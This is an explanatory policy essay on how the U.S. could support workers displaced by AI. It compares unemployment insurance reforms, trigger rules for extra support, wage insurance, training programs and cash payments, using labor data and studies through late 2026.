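Bipartisan commissions have recommended the same basic improvements since 1980, according to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*. Equitable Growth calls for federal minimum standards, more money for administration, coverage for independent workers and rules that extend benefits automatically in a downturn. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would also reduce employers' incentive to keep former staff off benefits.

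Federal minimum standards would help workers in low-benefit states most. Reformers have proposed replacement rates of around 50 or 75 percent. At 50 percent for 26 weeks, the bookkeeper in Florida could collect $15,002 instead of $3,300. Under the current system, Florida's employers would pay for the increase. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would set federal minimums (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

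Wyden's bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance, a payment for gig workers and others outside regular insurance. Equitable Growth describes the same idea as a modest weekly benefit for the self-employed and for people entering or re-entering work. If 4 percent of the 16.5 million self-employed were out of work at any time and each drew $250 a week, the allowance would cost about $8.6 billion a year, not counting graduates.

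States would also need a rule for when a freelancer counts as unemployed. A freelancer who makes $45,000 a year and loses a client who paid $25,000 of it has lost more than half their income but still has work. During the pandemic, Congress tried a $100 weekly supplement for people who combined a job with self-employment, but some states that signed up never set it up.

Automatic enrollment would help people who never apply. Employers already report wages to the state every quarter. A law could require them to report each layoff too, and the state would use its records to open a claim for the worker to confirm. Georgia already has employers file claims for staff on short-term layoffs. Workers would still have to certify each week of unemployment, because a new job can take weeks to show up in state records. The state would also need to vet employers. Evermore describes fraudsters who invent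 companies, collect details from job applicants and use those details to hijack claims.

These changes need better administration, which costs little compared with the benefits. Federal grants for running the program largely follow the number of claims, so budgets shrink in good years and states enter recessions short of staff. Congress provided $1 billion in 2020 and $2 billion in 2021 to help states cope, a total of about 3 percent of the auditor's lower estimate for fraud. Congress halved the funding for repairs in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that had already gone to states.

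Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. New software does not guarantee better decisions, so states that replace their systems still need people to check the software's decisions.

An opinion column in Newsday proposes paying generous benefits for six to eight weeks with almost no questions, followed by lower benefits and meetings with an employment counselor. This could get money out quickly, but after the identity fraud in unemployment claims in 2020, a state would have to be very sure of a claimant's identity before paying.

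None of these repairs requires a state to work out whether AI caused a layoff. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab sees that as an advantage. She points out in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate, and she prefers a safety net that can handle a range of outcomes. The Economic Policy Institute is wary of a separate AI program because it would be difficult to decide who qualifies and Congress might not renew it.

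Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses does not justify delay. Equitable Growth also warns that even reformed unemployment insurance would fall short if AI restructured the labor market, because the program supports people between jobs and can do little about jobs that no longer exist. People who exhaust their benefits may turn to food aid and Medicaid, both of which Congress cut deeply in 2025.

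### Letting unions run the benefits

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting workers choose between the state's program and a fund run by a union or another worker organization that the government has certified. Payroll contributions from employers and workers, plus federal subsidies, would finance the funds. When a worker chose one of these funds, the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits. The funds would also help members find jobs and training.

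Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, wants to support displaced workers and rebuild unions at the same time. Union membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce to about a tenth since the mid-20th century. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity published the proposal and polled voters on it with Blue Rose Research. At least half of the voters polled supported it after hearing arguments for and against.

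Denmark, Sweden and Finland have had union-linked unemployment funds for generations, and their union membership rates are among the highest in the world. But joining a fund there is voluntary, which can leave people with less protection if they lose their jobs. When Sweden raised members' fees in 2007, hundreds of thousands left the funds shortly before the financial crisis. The American proposal largely avoids this problem because workers who don't choose a union fund would stay in the state program.

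Each new fund would also need to exchange wage records and fraud checks with state agencies that already struggle with both. The freelance bookkeeper would still be ineligible unless Congress also changed the rules, as Hertel-Fernandez recommends. Employers would probably fight the funds harder than an ordinary benefit increase, because their taxes would go to organizations that recruit their staff.

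### Objections over taxes and work incentives

States try to attract employers with low taxes, and some apply their unemployment insurance tax to only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, the federal minimum. At a given tax rate, an employer then owes as much for a part-time worker who earns $7,000 as for a bookkeeper who earns $60,000, which makes it hard to raise more money without discouraging low-wage hiring.

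Equitable Growth notes that many states cut replacement rates after the 2007–2009 recession drained their funds. California borrowed to pay benefits during the pandemic and still owed the federal government about $20 billion in 2025. Its employers face a federal tax rate that rises each year until the state repays the debt. A governor who compares California with Florida has a reason to keep benefits low. A federal minimum would limit how far states could compete by keeping benefits low, but business groups in low-tax states would see it as a federal tax increase.

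The other main objection is that benefits discourage work. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets have failed in the past and could idle millions of workers. Benefits do let people spend longer looking for work, which is part of their purpose. The pandemic offered a good test of how much longer.

In May 2021 Montana announced that it would stop paying federal pandemic unemployment benefits, and about half the states followed over the next few months. Kyle Coombs and colleagues, in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (2022), compared benefit recipients in these states with recipients in states that kept paying. By early August the cut-offs had reduced the share still on benefits by 35 percentage points but raised the share in work by only 4.4 points, so most people who lost their benefits hadn't quickly found a job.

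Other studies mostly agree. Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that found little harm to labor supply. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, concludes that the effects are generally limited and would matter less if AI made jobs permanently scarce. A longer search can also lead to a better job. Brollo (2024) found that robots reduced wages less in places with more generous unemployment insurance, especially for less-skilled workers. Most of this evidence comes from modest or temporary benefits, so it can't rule out larger effects from a permanent 75 percent replacement rate.

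### Higher benefits or more recipients

Suppose Congress is choosing between raising benefits by a quarter and raising the share of unemployed people who receive them to half. Take 100 unemployed people, 24 of whom receive $450 a week, close to the recent national average. The last column scales the extra cost up to the 7.57 million people who were unemployed in February 2026.

| Option | People reached | Weekly cost | Extra weekly cost | Extra national cost per year |
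|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 24 | $10,800 | – | – |
| Raise benefits by a quarter | 24 | $13,500 | $2,700 | $10.6 billion |
| Raise recipiency to half | 50 | $22,500 | $11,700 | $46.1 billion |
| Raise recipiency to half, with $250 for new recipients | 50 | $17,300 | $6,500 | $25.6 billion |

Raising the share of unemployed people who receive benefits to half costs more than four times as much as raising benefits by a quarter. For every 100 unemployed people, the wider coverage gives $450 a week to 26 who had received nothing, while the benefit increase gives an extra $112.50 a week to the 24 already covered. The money for that increase could instead pay full benefits to six more people.

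If employers paid the full cost, the benefit increase would cost them about $69 a year per insured job, and raising the share of unemployed people who receive benefits to half would cost about $299. Higher benefits would cost somewhat more than this estimate, because they would encourage more people to apply and some to search longer for work.

Whether higher benefits or wider eligibility would do more for people who lose work to AI depends on how they were employed. Laid-off employees like the bookkeeper mostly qualify already, so a wave of AI layoffs would raise the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, even without reform. The laid-off employees' problem would be living on $275 a week for 12 weeks. Freelancers who lost their clients and graduates who couldn't find a first job would get nothing from higher benefits unless the eligibility rules changed too.

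## Deciding when extra support starts and stops

The extra support that OpenAI wants on top of the repaired programs needs an automatic trigger, a legal rule that starts or stops the support when a published statistic crosses a set level. According to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*, policymakers would watch unemployment rates and "indicators of regional or industry-specific displacement." OpenAI doesn't say what the levels should be.

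Congress would have to choose a statistic, the level that triggers extra support, and the area or group of workers to measure. It would also have to decide whether AI must be the cause and when the support ends. Federal law has had a similar trigger since 1970, and it has often failed because of these details.

### The Extended Benefits triggers

The federal Extended Benefits program gives more weeks of payments to people who have used up their regular unemployment insurance. The extension is normally half the worker's regular entitlement, up to 13 weeks, and the state and federal governments split the cost. In Florida, where regular benefits last 12 weeks, the bookkeeper earning $60,000 would get six more weeks, worth $1,650 in total.

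Each state has its own triggers. The only compulsory one uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of workers the program covers. States can also adopt triggers based on a higher insured rate or on the total (ordinary) unemployment rate. The Hawaii Department of Labor and TalkPoverty's *What are extended benefits* explain the insured-rate triggers. NELP (2009) describes the 6.5 percent threshold for total unemployment, and a Labor Department rule in the Federal Register (2016) covers the comparison with earlier years.

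| Trigger | Level | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, compulsory | At least 5% over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate, optional | At least 6% over 13 weeks | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, optional | At least 6.5% over three months | At least 110% of the same months in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
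| Total rate, optional, higher tier | At least 8% over three months | Same as above | Up to 20 |

The program is still in force, but automatic federal budget cuts reduce the federal share of its payments by 5.7 percent in fiscal 2026, according to U.S. Department of Labor guidance. That takes about $13 from a $450 weekly payment.

States rarely reach the compulsory trigger because most unemployed people receive no benefits and so don't count toward the insured rate. Restricting access to regular benefits therefore also makes a state less likely to trigger Extended Benefits. The 1.85 million recipients in February 2026 were about 1.2 percent of covered workers. A national insured rate of 5 percent would require about 7.7 million recipients, more than the total number of unemployed people that month.

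The insured rate also falls when people stay unemployed long enough to use up their regular benefits. Suppose a state has 1,000 covered workers and 60 of them receive regular benefits, so the insured rate is 6 percent. If 20 of the 60 use up those benefits and move to Extended Benefits, they are no longer counted. The insured rate falls to 4 percent, and Extended Benefits shuts down.

During the pandemic, Extended Benefits started in every state except South Dakota (People's Policy Project, 2021), but by March 2021 they were ending in many states where people still couldn't find work. According to California Policy Lab's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* (2021), this happened because the insured unemployment rate leaves out people on extended benefits, and it could happen again in any severe downturn. In Arkansas, for example, Extended Benefits ended in October 2020.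 That December, the state's total unemployment rate was 7.0 percent, almost double the rate a year earlier, but its insured rate was only 2.6 percent (U.S. Department of Labor, *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47*, 2020). Extended Benefits would have continued if Arkansas had adopted the optional trigger for total unemployment.

The comparison with earlier years would end support while unemployment was still high if AI removed jobs permanently. For example, if a state's unemployment rate rose from 4 to 8 percent and stayed there, after two years the formula would show no increase and the extra weeks of benefits would stop.

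Congress has not relied on these triggers. It passed separate emergency extensions in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020.

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler trigger in 2019 to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. It takes the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average from the previous 12 months. Payments would start when the difference reached 0.5 percentage points.

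The rule signaled every American recession from 1970 to 2020, usually a few months after it began. It gave a false alarm in July 2024, when the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.6 percent. Part of the increase came from new people entering the labor force, many of them immigrants, rather than from layoffs. Payments tied to the rule by law would still have started.

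Both kinds of trigger depend on timely data. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 stopped the monthly household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that October. A trigger law would need to specify what happens when a month's data is missing.

### When one occupation loses a quarter of its jobs

Suppose the country has 160 million jobs and 4 percent unemployment, close to the real figures for late 2026. One occupation has 2 percent of the jobs, or 3.2 million. Over one year, AI steadily removes a quarter of them, or 800,000. The loss is severe for the occupation but equals only 0.5 percent of national employment.

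If all 800,000 kept looking for other work and none found it, national unemployment would rise from 4.0 to about 4.5 percent. The Sahm measure would peak at around 0.45 points, just below the threshold. But many of them would find other jobs or stop looking, so the measure would stay much lower. Extended Benefits wouldn't start either, because even in a state where the occupation was three times as common, unemployment would reach only about 5.4 percent.

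An occupational trigger would start support in this case. Suppose support starts when an occupation's employment, averaged over three months, is at least 10 percent lower than in the same months a year earlier. The occupation would meet this condition in the sixth month, after about 400,000 people had lost their jobs. Those people would get support late, but it would be available before the other 400,000 layoffs.

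The same rule would give false alarms in small occupations. The government's household survey covers about 60,000 homes, so an occupation with 150,000 workers has only around 50 people in the sample. If next year's sample included 44, measured employment would fall by 12 percent even if nobody had lost a job. With roughly 500 occupations in the survey, a 1 percent yearly chance of a false alarm in each would produce about five a year. A false alarm could also occur if many firms promoted their bookkeepers to "financial analyst," because measured employment in bookkeeping would fall sharply.

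Combining related occupations would make the figures steadier, but it could hide the collapse of a small specialty. The government's larger survey of employers covers small occupations better, but it is annual and pools three years of responses, so a sudden fall takes years to show up fully. New figures on unemployment claims come out every week. If employers had to report every layoff to the state, as automatic enrollment would require, the report could include the worker's occupation. That would probably be the most useful improvement to the data, although it would still miss people who were never hired.

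A false alarm costs little if only unemployed people receive the support. If 6,000 of the 150,000 were unemployed and each drew 13 extra weeks at $450, the mistake would cost about $35 million. A $1,000 payment to every American adult would cost around $270 billion. Congress could therefore set a low threshold for extending unemployment benefits and a much higher one for general cash payments.

### What labor data showed in late 2026

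An unemployment trigger can miss a weak labor market, as the jobs report for November 2026 shows. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because the labor force had shrunk by about 178,000 people, bringing the year's decline to 1 million. If all 1 million were looking for work instead, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent. Some had presumably retired or left the country, so the true effect is smaller. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong" because employers were running out of people to hire.

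Payroll numbers have a different problem, because the government keeps revising them. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the estimate for September fell from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000. A trigger that used the first estimate could start or stop support because of an error.

Employers blame AI for a growing share of layoffs. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November, up 71 percent from October. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), reports that employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times October's number. Cuts attributed to AI from January to November totaled 142,393, less than 0.1 percent of American jobs. Announced cuts from all causes were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025.

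The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. It compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI, controlling for firm-wide events. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to those in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it.

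In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the government's household survey for June to August 2026. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

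Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment is lower in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. French data also suggest that the change comes mainly through hiring. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But contracts were ending less often, and firms that used AI heavily had about the same total employment as others. A trigger based on layoffs would miss this fall in hiring.

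Researchers disagree more directly about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mostly through employment rather than wages. Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's AI model Claude. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The two studies define exposure differently, and Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations, so their averages could hide a fall in employment among the youngest workers. If Edlich and Slok are right, wage insurance that requires a job loss would not reach most of the people affected.

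Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market," as Fortune reported. That still seems a fair description of the national totals. Possible triggers would have given very different results:

| Possible trigger | Latest reading | Would support start? |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 | No |
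| Extended Benefits, total unemployment of 6.5% | 4.0% nationally | Not in a typical state |
| 20,000 AI-attributed job cuts in a month | 20,992 in November, about 1,300 in October | Yes in November, no in October |
| 10% relative fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations | 16% by September 2025 | Yes |

The choice of statistic therefore matters at least as much as the level that triggers support. Of the four statistics, only young workers' employment shows the change that the Stanford researchers found, and it would mostly reflect people who had never held the job they wanted. Regular unemployment insurance wouldn't pay them anything, however early the trigger took effect.

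### Whether AI has to be the cause

OpenAI describes the trigger as a response to disruption from AI, which suggests that someone must separate AI from other causes. The United States tried something similar for trade with Trade Adjustment Assistance. Groups of workers petitioned the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports or a move of production abroad had contributed importantly to their layoffs. The program stopped accepting new groups in 2022. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI's aid for "industry-specific displacement" could repeat the trade program's restrictive eligibility rules.

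AI would be harder to investigate as a cause of job loss than imports. A firm might lay off an accountant after buying new software, losing a client and paying more interest on its debts in the same quarter. Another firm might use no AI but lose its customers to a competitor that does. When a client lets a freelancer's contract expire, there may be no layoff to investigate.

Employers also have reasons to misreport the cause of layoffs. Blaming AI can make a struggling company look modern to investors. A tax or bad publicity for AI-related layoffs would give companies a reason to blame something else. In October 2026, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* reported that labor data did not support employers' explanations.

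Researchers have an easier task than benefits offices because they can study averages, but even they struggle to establish causes. Anthropic notes in its labor market research that this is easiest when effects are large and sudden, as they were in the pandemic. Support that waited until AI's effects were that obvious would come very late.

Without a test of cause, support would also expand in ordinary recessions, which would cost more and make it harder to argue that AI companies in particular should pay. Policymakers would also know less about what kind of help people need. A hotel worker laid off in a recession may be able to wait for the old job to return, while a translator replaced by AI may need a new occupation.

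Still, the laid-off hotel worker has to pay rent just as the translator does. Martha Gimbel, who prefers a general safety net, writes in The Argument that "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." The most practical compromise is probably to pay income support regardless of why someone lost their job, and to use data on AI exposure only to decide which occupations get extra retraining. If the data were wrong, someone would be offered the wrong course but would still receive income support.

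### What the Workforce Transparency Act would add

Better data on how people use AI at work would help to identify those occupations. In April 2026, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced a bill to gather such data, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which OpenAI supports. Under the bill, AI companies and their business customers could give the Labor Department summaries of how people use AI, broken down by type of task, place, age range and time. The department would put the combined data in a public database and report to Congress each year.

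The data collected under the bill would be a weak basis for triggering extra support. Participation would be voluntary, and agencies could not penalize companies for refusing. If payments depended on the data, a large AI company could change the result by withdrawing. The data would also be at least 91 days old, because the bill bars companies from submitting anything newer. The bill's examples of task categories, such as writing, coding and translation, are broad and don't correspond to occupations. It also bans data about particular employers, which protects trade secrets but prevents researchers from using the database to link a firm's AI use to its layoffs.

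Heavy AI use doesn't prove displacement, since lawyers, for example, might use AI all day and take on more clients. The bill's most useful part for a trigger may be a working group that would develop public labor data combining age and occupation. The government could then check the Stanford finding without relying on one payroll company's records.

### Using AI's abilities as an early warning

Job data show displacement only after it has begun, but tests of AI systems could give earlier warning. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success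 rate of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

National unemployment stayed below 5 percent during that period, but the index could still have been right. Companies need time to adopt new tools, and clients may give freelancers other work or order more projects as prices fall. Freelancers who lose clients often keep some work, so they don't count as unemployed.

A benefits office can't use the index to work out how many people need help. A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that 41.3 percent of freelancers have lost their income, and digital freelance projects are a small part of the economy. Developers can also train their systems to do well on a known test. If a high score triggered a tax or new obligations, developers would have a reason to withhold results.

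Capability scores would work better as a signal to prepare. If the index passed 50 percent, for example, the Labor Department could be required to test state payment systems and start monthly surveys of the most affected freelance occupations. Payments would still start only after there was evidence of lost work. In its research on the jobs transition, OpenAI similarly calls for early-warning systems and locally designed plans for occupations at high risk of automation.

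### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, published its own economic policy framework in June 2026, and it does give numbers. Anthropic (2026) uses the unemployment rate as its primary trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It matches policies to three levels of disruption:

- Around 5 percent unemployment: wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain workers, and investment accounts for every American.
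- Around 10 percent: longer unemployment insurance, help for particular industries, and basic payments for people who have exhausted their benefits or can't find a first job.
- Above historical peaks: long-term income support, new taxes, and possibly a universal basic income.

Anthropic would offer wage insurance before a crisis, whereas OpenAI includes it in the package that starts only after a trigger is met. Anthropic's timing would let states learn to run the program while few people needed it. It would also help the 800,000 people in the worked example, since their layoffs would leave national unemployment at or below about 4.5 percent.

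The gap between the first two levels is wide. Since the Second World War, monthly unemployment has reached 10 percent only in 1982–83, for one month in 2009 and in 2020. If Congress waited for 10 percent before extending unemployment insurance, most recessions would end without any extra weeks of benefits. Anthropic separately suggests making the Extended Benefits trigger automatic and uniform across states. That could close the gap, but Anthropic doesn't propose a formula. Its levels describe scenarios and would need much more detail to become law.

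Anthropic recognizes that pay or job security can decline without unemployment rising, so it recommends also watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income. It does not say what should happen if these measures worsen while unemployment stays low. This was partly the case in November 2026, when the labor force was shrinking and wages had risen 3 percent over the previous year while prices had risen 3.7 percent.

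### When to end the support

If support starts and stops at a single threshold, it can switch on and off repeatedly as the statistic moves around that threshold. Congress could make this less likely by, for example, starting support at 6.5 percent unemployment and continuing it until the rate had stayed below 5.5 percent for six months. The Extended Benefits program has a cruder safeguard, which is that each period lasts at least 13 weeks.

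Permanent job losses need a different rule. In the worked example, the occupational trigger compares employment with its level a year earlier, so support would end in the 22nd month even if none of the 800,000 jobs had returned. Continuing support until employment recovered would be no better, because it might then never end.

One way around this is to separate the trigger from each person's benefits. The trigger would determine who can join the program, and everyone who joined would get a fixed period of support, such as 12 months from the date of the layoff. A worker who lost a job in the 21st month would get the same help as one who lost it in the sixth. The government could also track participants. If most were still out of work when their support ended, Congress would know that a temporary program wasn't enough.

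### Leaving the decision to Congress

Some would rather let legislators decide when a crisis comes. A trigger depends on its designers' guesses about a future crisis, and a poor guess can stay in law for a long time, as it did with the 1970 formula. Congress can also act quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it passed the main pandemic relief law within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. Leaving the decision to legislators would also make elected officials answerable for the spending.

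Congress acted fast in 2020 because people across the country were losing work at once. AI could displace one occupation at a time, for example 800,000 people in the first year and a different 800,000 in the next, and never put the same pressure on Congress. Emergency laws also expire on dates that legislators pick in advance, so pandemic programs lapsed while people still needed them.

A trigger that ties billions of dollars to a statistic also gives politicians a reason to interfere with that statistic. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. A formula that uses several sources, such as the household survey and states' unemployment claims, would be harder to manipulate.

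Congress could keep control without having to act first. The law could start a modest package automatically, such as 13 more weeks of unemployment benefits, and require a vote within 60 days on anything larger. People would get the extra weeks even if Congress never voted. General cash payments would need a vote, because starting them by mistake could cost thousands of times as much as mistakenly extending unemployment benefits.

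## Choosing what displaced workers receive

Congress would have to decide what displaced workers get as well as when they get it. Besides wage insurance, OpenAI's package would include more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash assistance and training vouchers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI doesn't specify amounts for any of them.

Wage insurance pays only people who have found new work. Training helps only if it leads to a job. Cash helps almost anyone, but it does little to help them find a new job. A government could therefore spend heavily on one of these tools and still fail to give most displaced workers the help they need.

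### How wage insurance worked for trade layoffs

The United States began paying wage insurance in 2002 as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The NBER, a network of academic economists, gives the basic rule: up to half the difference between the old wage and the new one, for up to two years. Other conditions narrowed it considerably. Workers had to be at least 50, the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year, and total payments stopped at $10,000. (Congress set both dollar limits slightly higher between 2009 and 2011.)

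Suppose the bookkeeper who earned $60,000 is 55, qualifies for the program and takes a job at $45,000. The program would pay half of the $15,000 gap, which is $7,500 a year or $625 a month. Two years of payments would come to $15,000, but the $10,000 cap would end them after 16 months.

| New salary | Monthly payment | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51,000 | $0 | – | $0 |
| $50,000 | $417 | 24 months | $10,000 |
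| $45,000 | $625 | 16 months | $10,000 |
| $35,000 | $1,042 | Under 10 months | $10,000 |

The bookkeeper gets the same total whether the pay cut is $10,000 or $25,000, so the insurance covers a smaller share of the larger loss. The bookkeeper would also end up $8,000 worse off over two years in a job paying $51,000 than in one paying $50,000. Congress could fix most of this by phasing payments out gradually at higher salaries and capping them per year instead of in total.

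Two years is also short compared with how long the losses last. LaLonde (2007), in *The Case for Wage Insurance*, focuses on people who had worked for one employer for many years, because their new jobs often pay much less. In an earlier study of Pennsylvania, LaLonde and two colleagues found that such workers were still losing about 25 percent of their former earnings five or six years after a layoff. The bookkeeper's drop from $60,000 to $45,000 is also 25 percent. If it lasted ten years, the loss would be $150,000, and wage insurance would replace less than 7 percent of it.

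The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposes federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers, on the grounds that retraining alone may not restore their income. The insurance would not help graduates with no previous wage to insure. Freelancers' past income may vary so much from year to year that they and the insurer could disagree about how much they had lost.

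### Evidence from the age limit

Workers had to be at least 50 to qualify for wage insurance, so researchers could compare people on either side of the age limit who had otherwise similar prospects. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, linked Census records of employers and employees to applications for trade assistance. In the two years after a layoff, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. The difference later faded as the others found work too. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more in total, mainly because they spent less time out of work.

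Hyman and colleagues calculate that the program paid for itself, since people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw fewer benefits. 

A general program would probably save the government less. Trade assistance offered income support for much longer than ordinary unemployment insurance does, so each early return to work saved more.

NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, which summarizes the study, raises the concern that people might rush into poorly matched jobs and be stuck on low pay once the benefit ends. The higher total earnings suggest that this did not outweigh the benefit of working sooner. But a chart in the same summary makes the $18,000 figure less certain. It shows the same age comparison for workers whose applications the government had denied. They couldn't get wage insurance at any age, so the difference should have stayed near zero. It did for five quarters,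 then fell to about −$14,000 by the end of the fourth year. The early rise in employment is the more reliable finding.

Howard Bloom and colleagues found a weaker effect in a Canadian trial in the 1990s, reported in *Testing a Re-Employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (1999). The trial offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 percent of the wage gap for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. Despite the more generous rate, the offer raised full-time employment by only about 4 percentage points.

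### Why some training works

Federal training programs have a modest record. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, evaluated the main programs for low-income adults and displaced workers in 28 areas. They randomly assigned job seekers to receive basic services only, basic services plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus access to money for training. Over 30 months, the help from staff raised earnings, but access to training money added little or nothing.

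Programs that prepare people for one industry have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized trials in which earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34 percent after training. The programs worked with local employers, taught both job skills and workplace habits, and helped with problems such as transport. Much of the gain came from moving people into better-paid occupations rather than from getting more of them into work.

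Part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from the comparison groups. Many job seekers without access to the federal training money found other ways to pay for a course, so the two groups in the federal trial differed only slightly in how much training they received. The industry programs also chose their students carefully. In WorkAdvance, one of the best-known trials, providers accepted only about one in five applicants.

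The other important difference is who chooses the course. Federal money mostly works like a voucher that the student takes to an approved provider, and nobody promises a job afterward. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37 percent of people who trained under Trade Adjustment Assistance found work in the occupation they had trained for. The training vouchers in OpenAI's package sound closer to this model than to the industry programs.

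The better model may not transfer easily to AI layoffs either. Its students were mostly low-wage workers who could earn more in an entry-level technical job, but a bookkeeper who made $60,000 could earn less. Some of the largest gains came from courses in computer support, and AI may now do part of that work. An industry program depends on its industry still hiring when the course ends, and it would have to grow enormously to serve 800,000 people without lowering its entry standards.

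The evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance itself is more encouraging. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares similar workers who got different decisions partly by luck, because some government investigators approved more applications than others. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. The program paid people an income while they studied, and a displaced worker with rent to pay may not finish a long course without one.

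Solon and Gramm complain that past programs did little for displaced workers. The results of the federal training trial fit that complaint, but the studies by Hyman and colleagues do not. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, calls the evidence on traditional retraining "mixed" and suggests expanding wage loss insurance, among other kinds of help.

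*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings in Virginia. If so, wage insurance is usually the better first offer for someone who can get a job now, and training makes more sense for someone who can't.

### What cash does to work

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund the largest recent American cash trial. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, while the others received $50 a month.

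The larger payments reduced work a little. Recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force, worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week and earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group. The $12,000 a year in payments still left them about $10,500 better off, before subtracting the $600 a year that the comparison group received. Recipients did not move into noticeably better jobs, which weakens the case that cash lets people wait for a better job.

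Smaller payments may have less effect on whether people work. In the Baby's First Years trial, low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month after giving birth, and researchers found little overall difference in employment between the two groups.

Neither trial recruited people because they had just lost a job. A displaced bookkeeper with a mortgage might use $1,000 a month very differently from a 25-year-old in a low-paid job, perhaps by taking longer to look for work or paying for a course. The trials give a reasonable idea of how far cash payments discourage work, but not of how much they would help someone recover from a layoff.

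Cash can reach freelancers and new graduates because it doesn't require a record of past wages or a new job. But the payments can easily become too small if they are shared among too many people. Giving 800,000 displaced workers $1,000 a month for a year would cost $9.6 billion. Dividing the same money among all of the roughly 270 million American adults would give each about $36.

### Litan's transition insurance

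The economist Robert Litan has promoted insurance against lost earnings since the 1980s. In *Wage insurance* (2016), he presented it as a way to help the middle class that both parties might accept. In autumn 2026 he published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which sets out the details and costs of a plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

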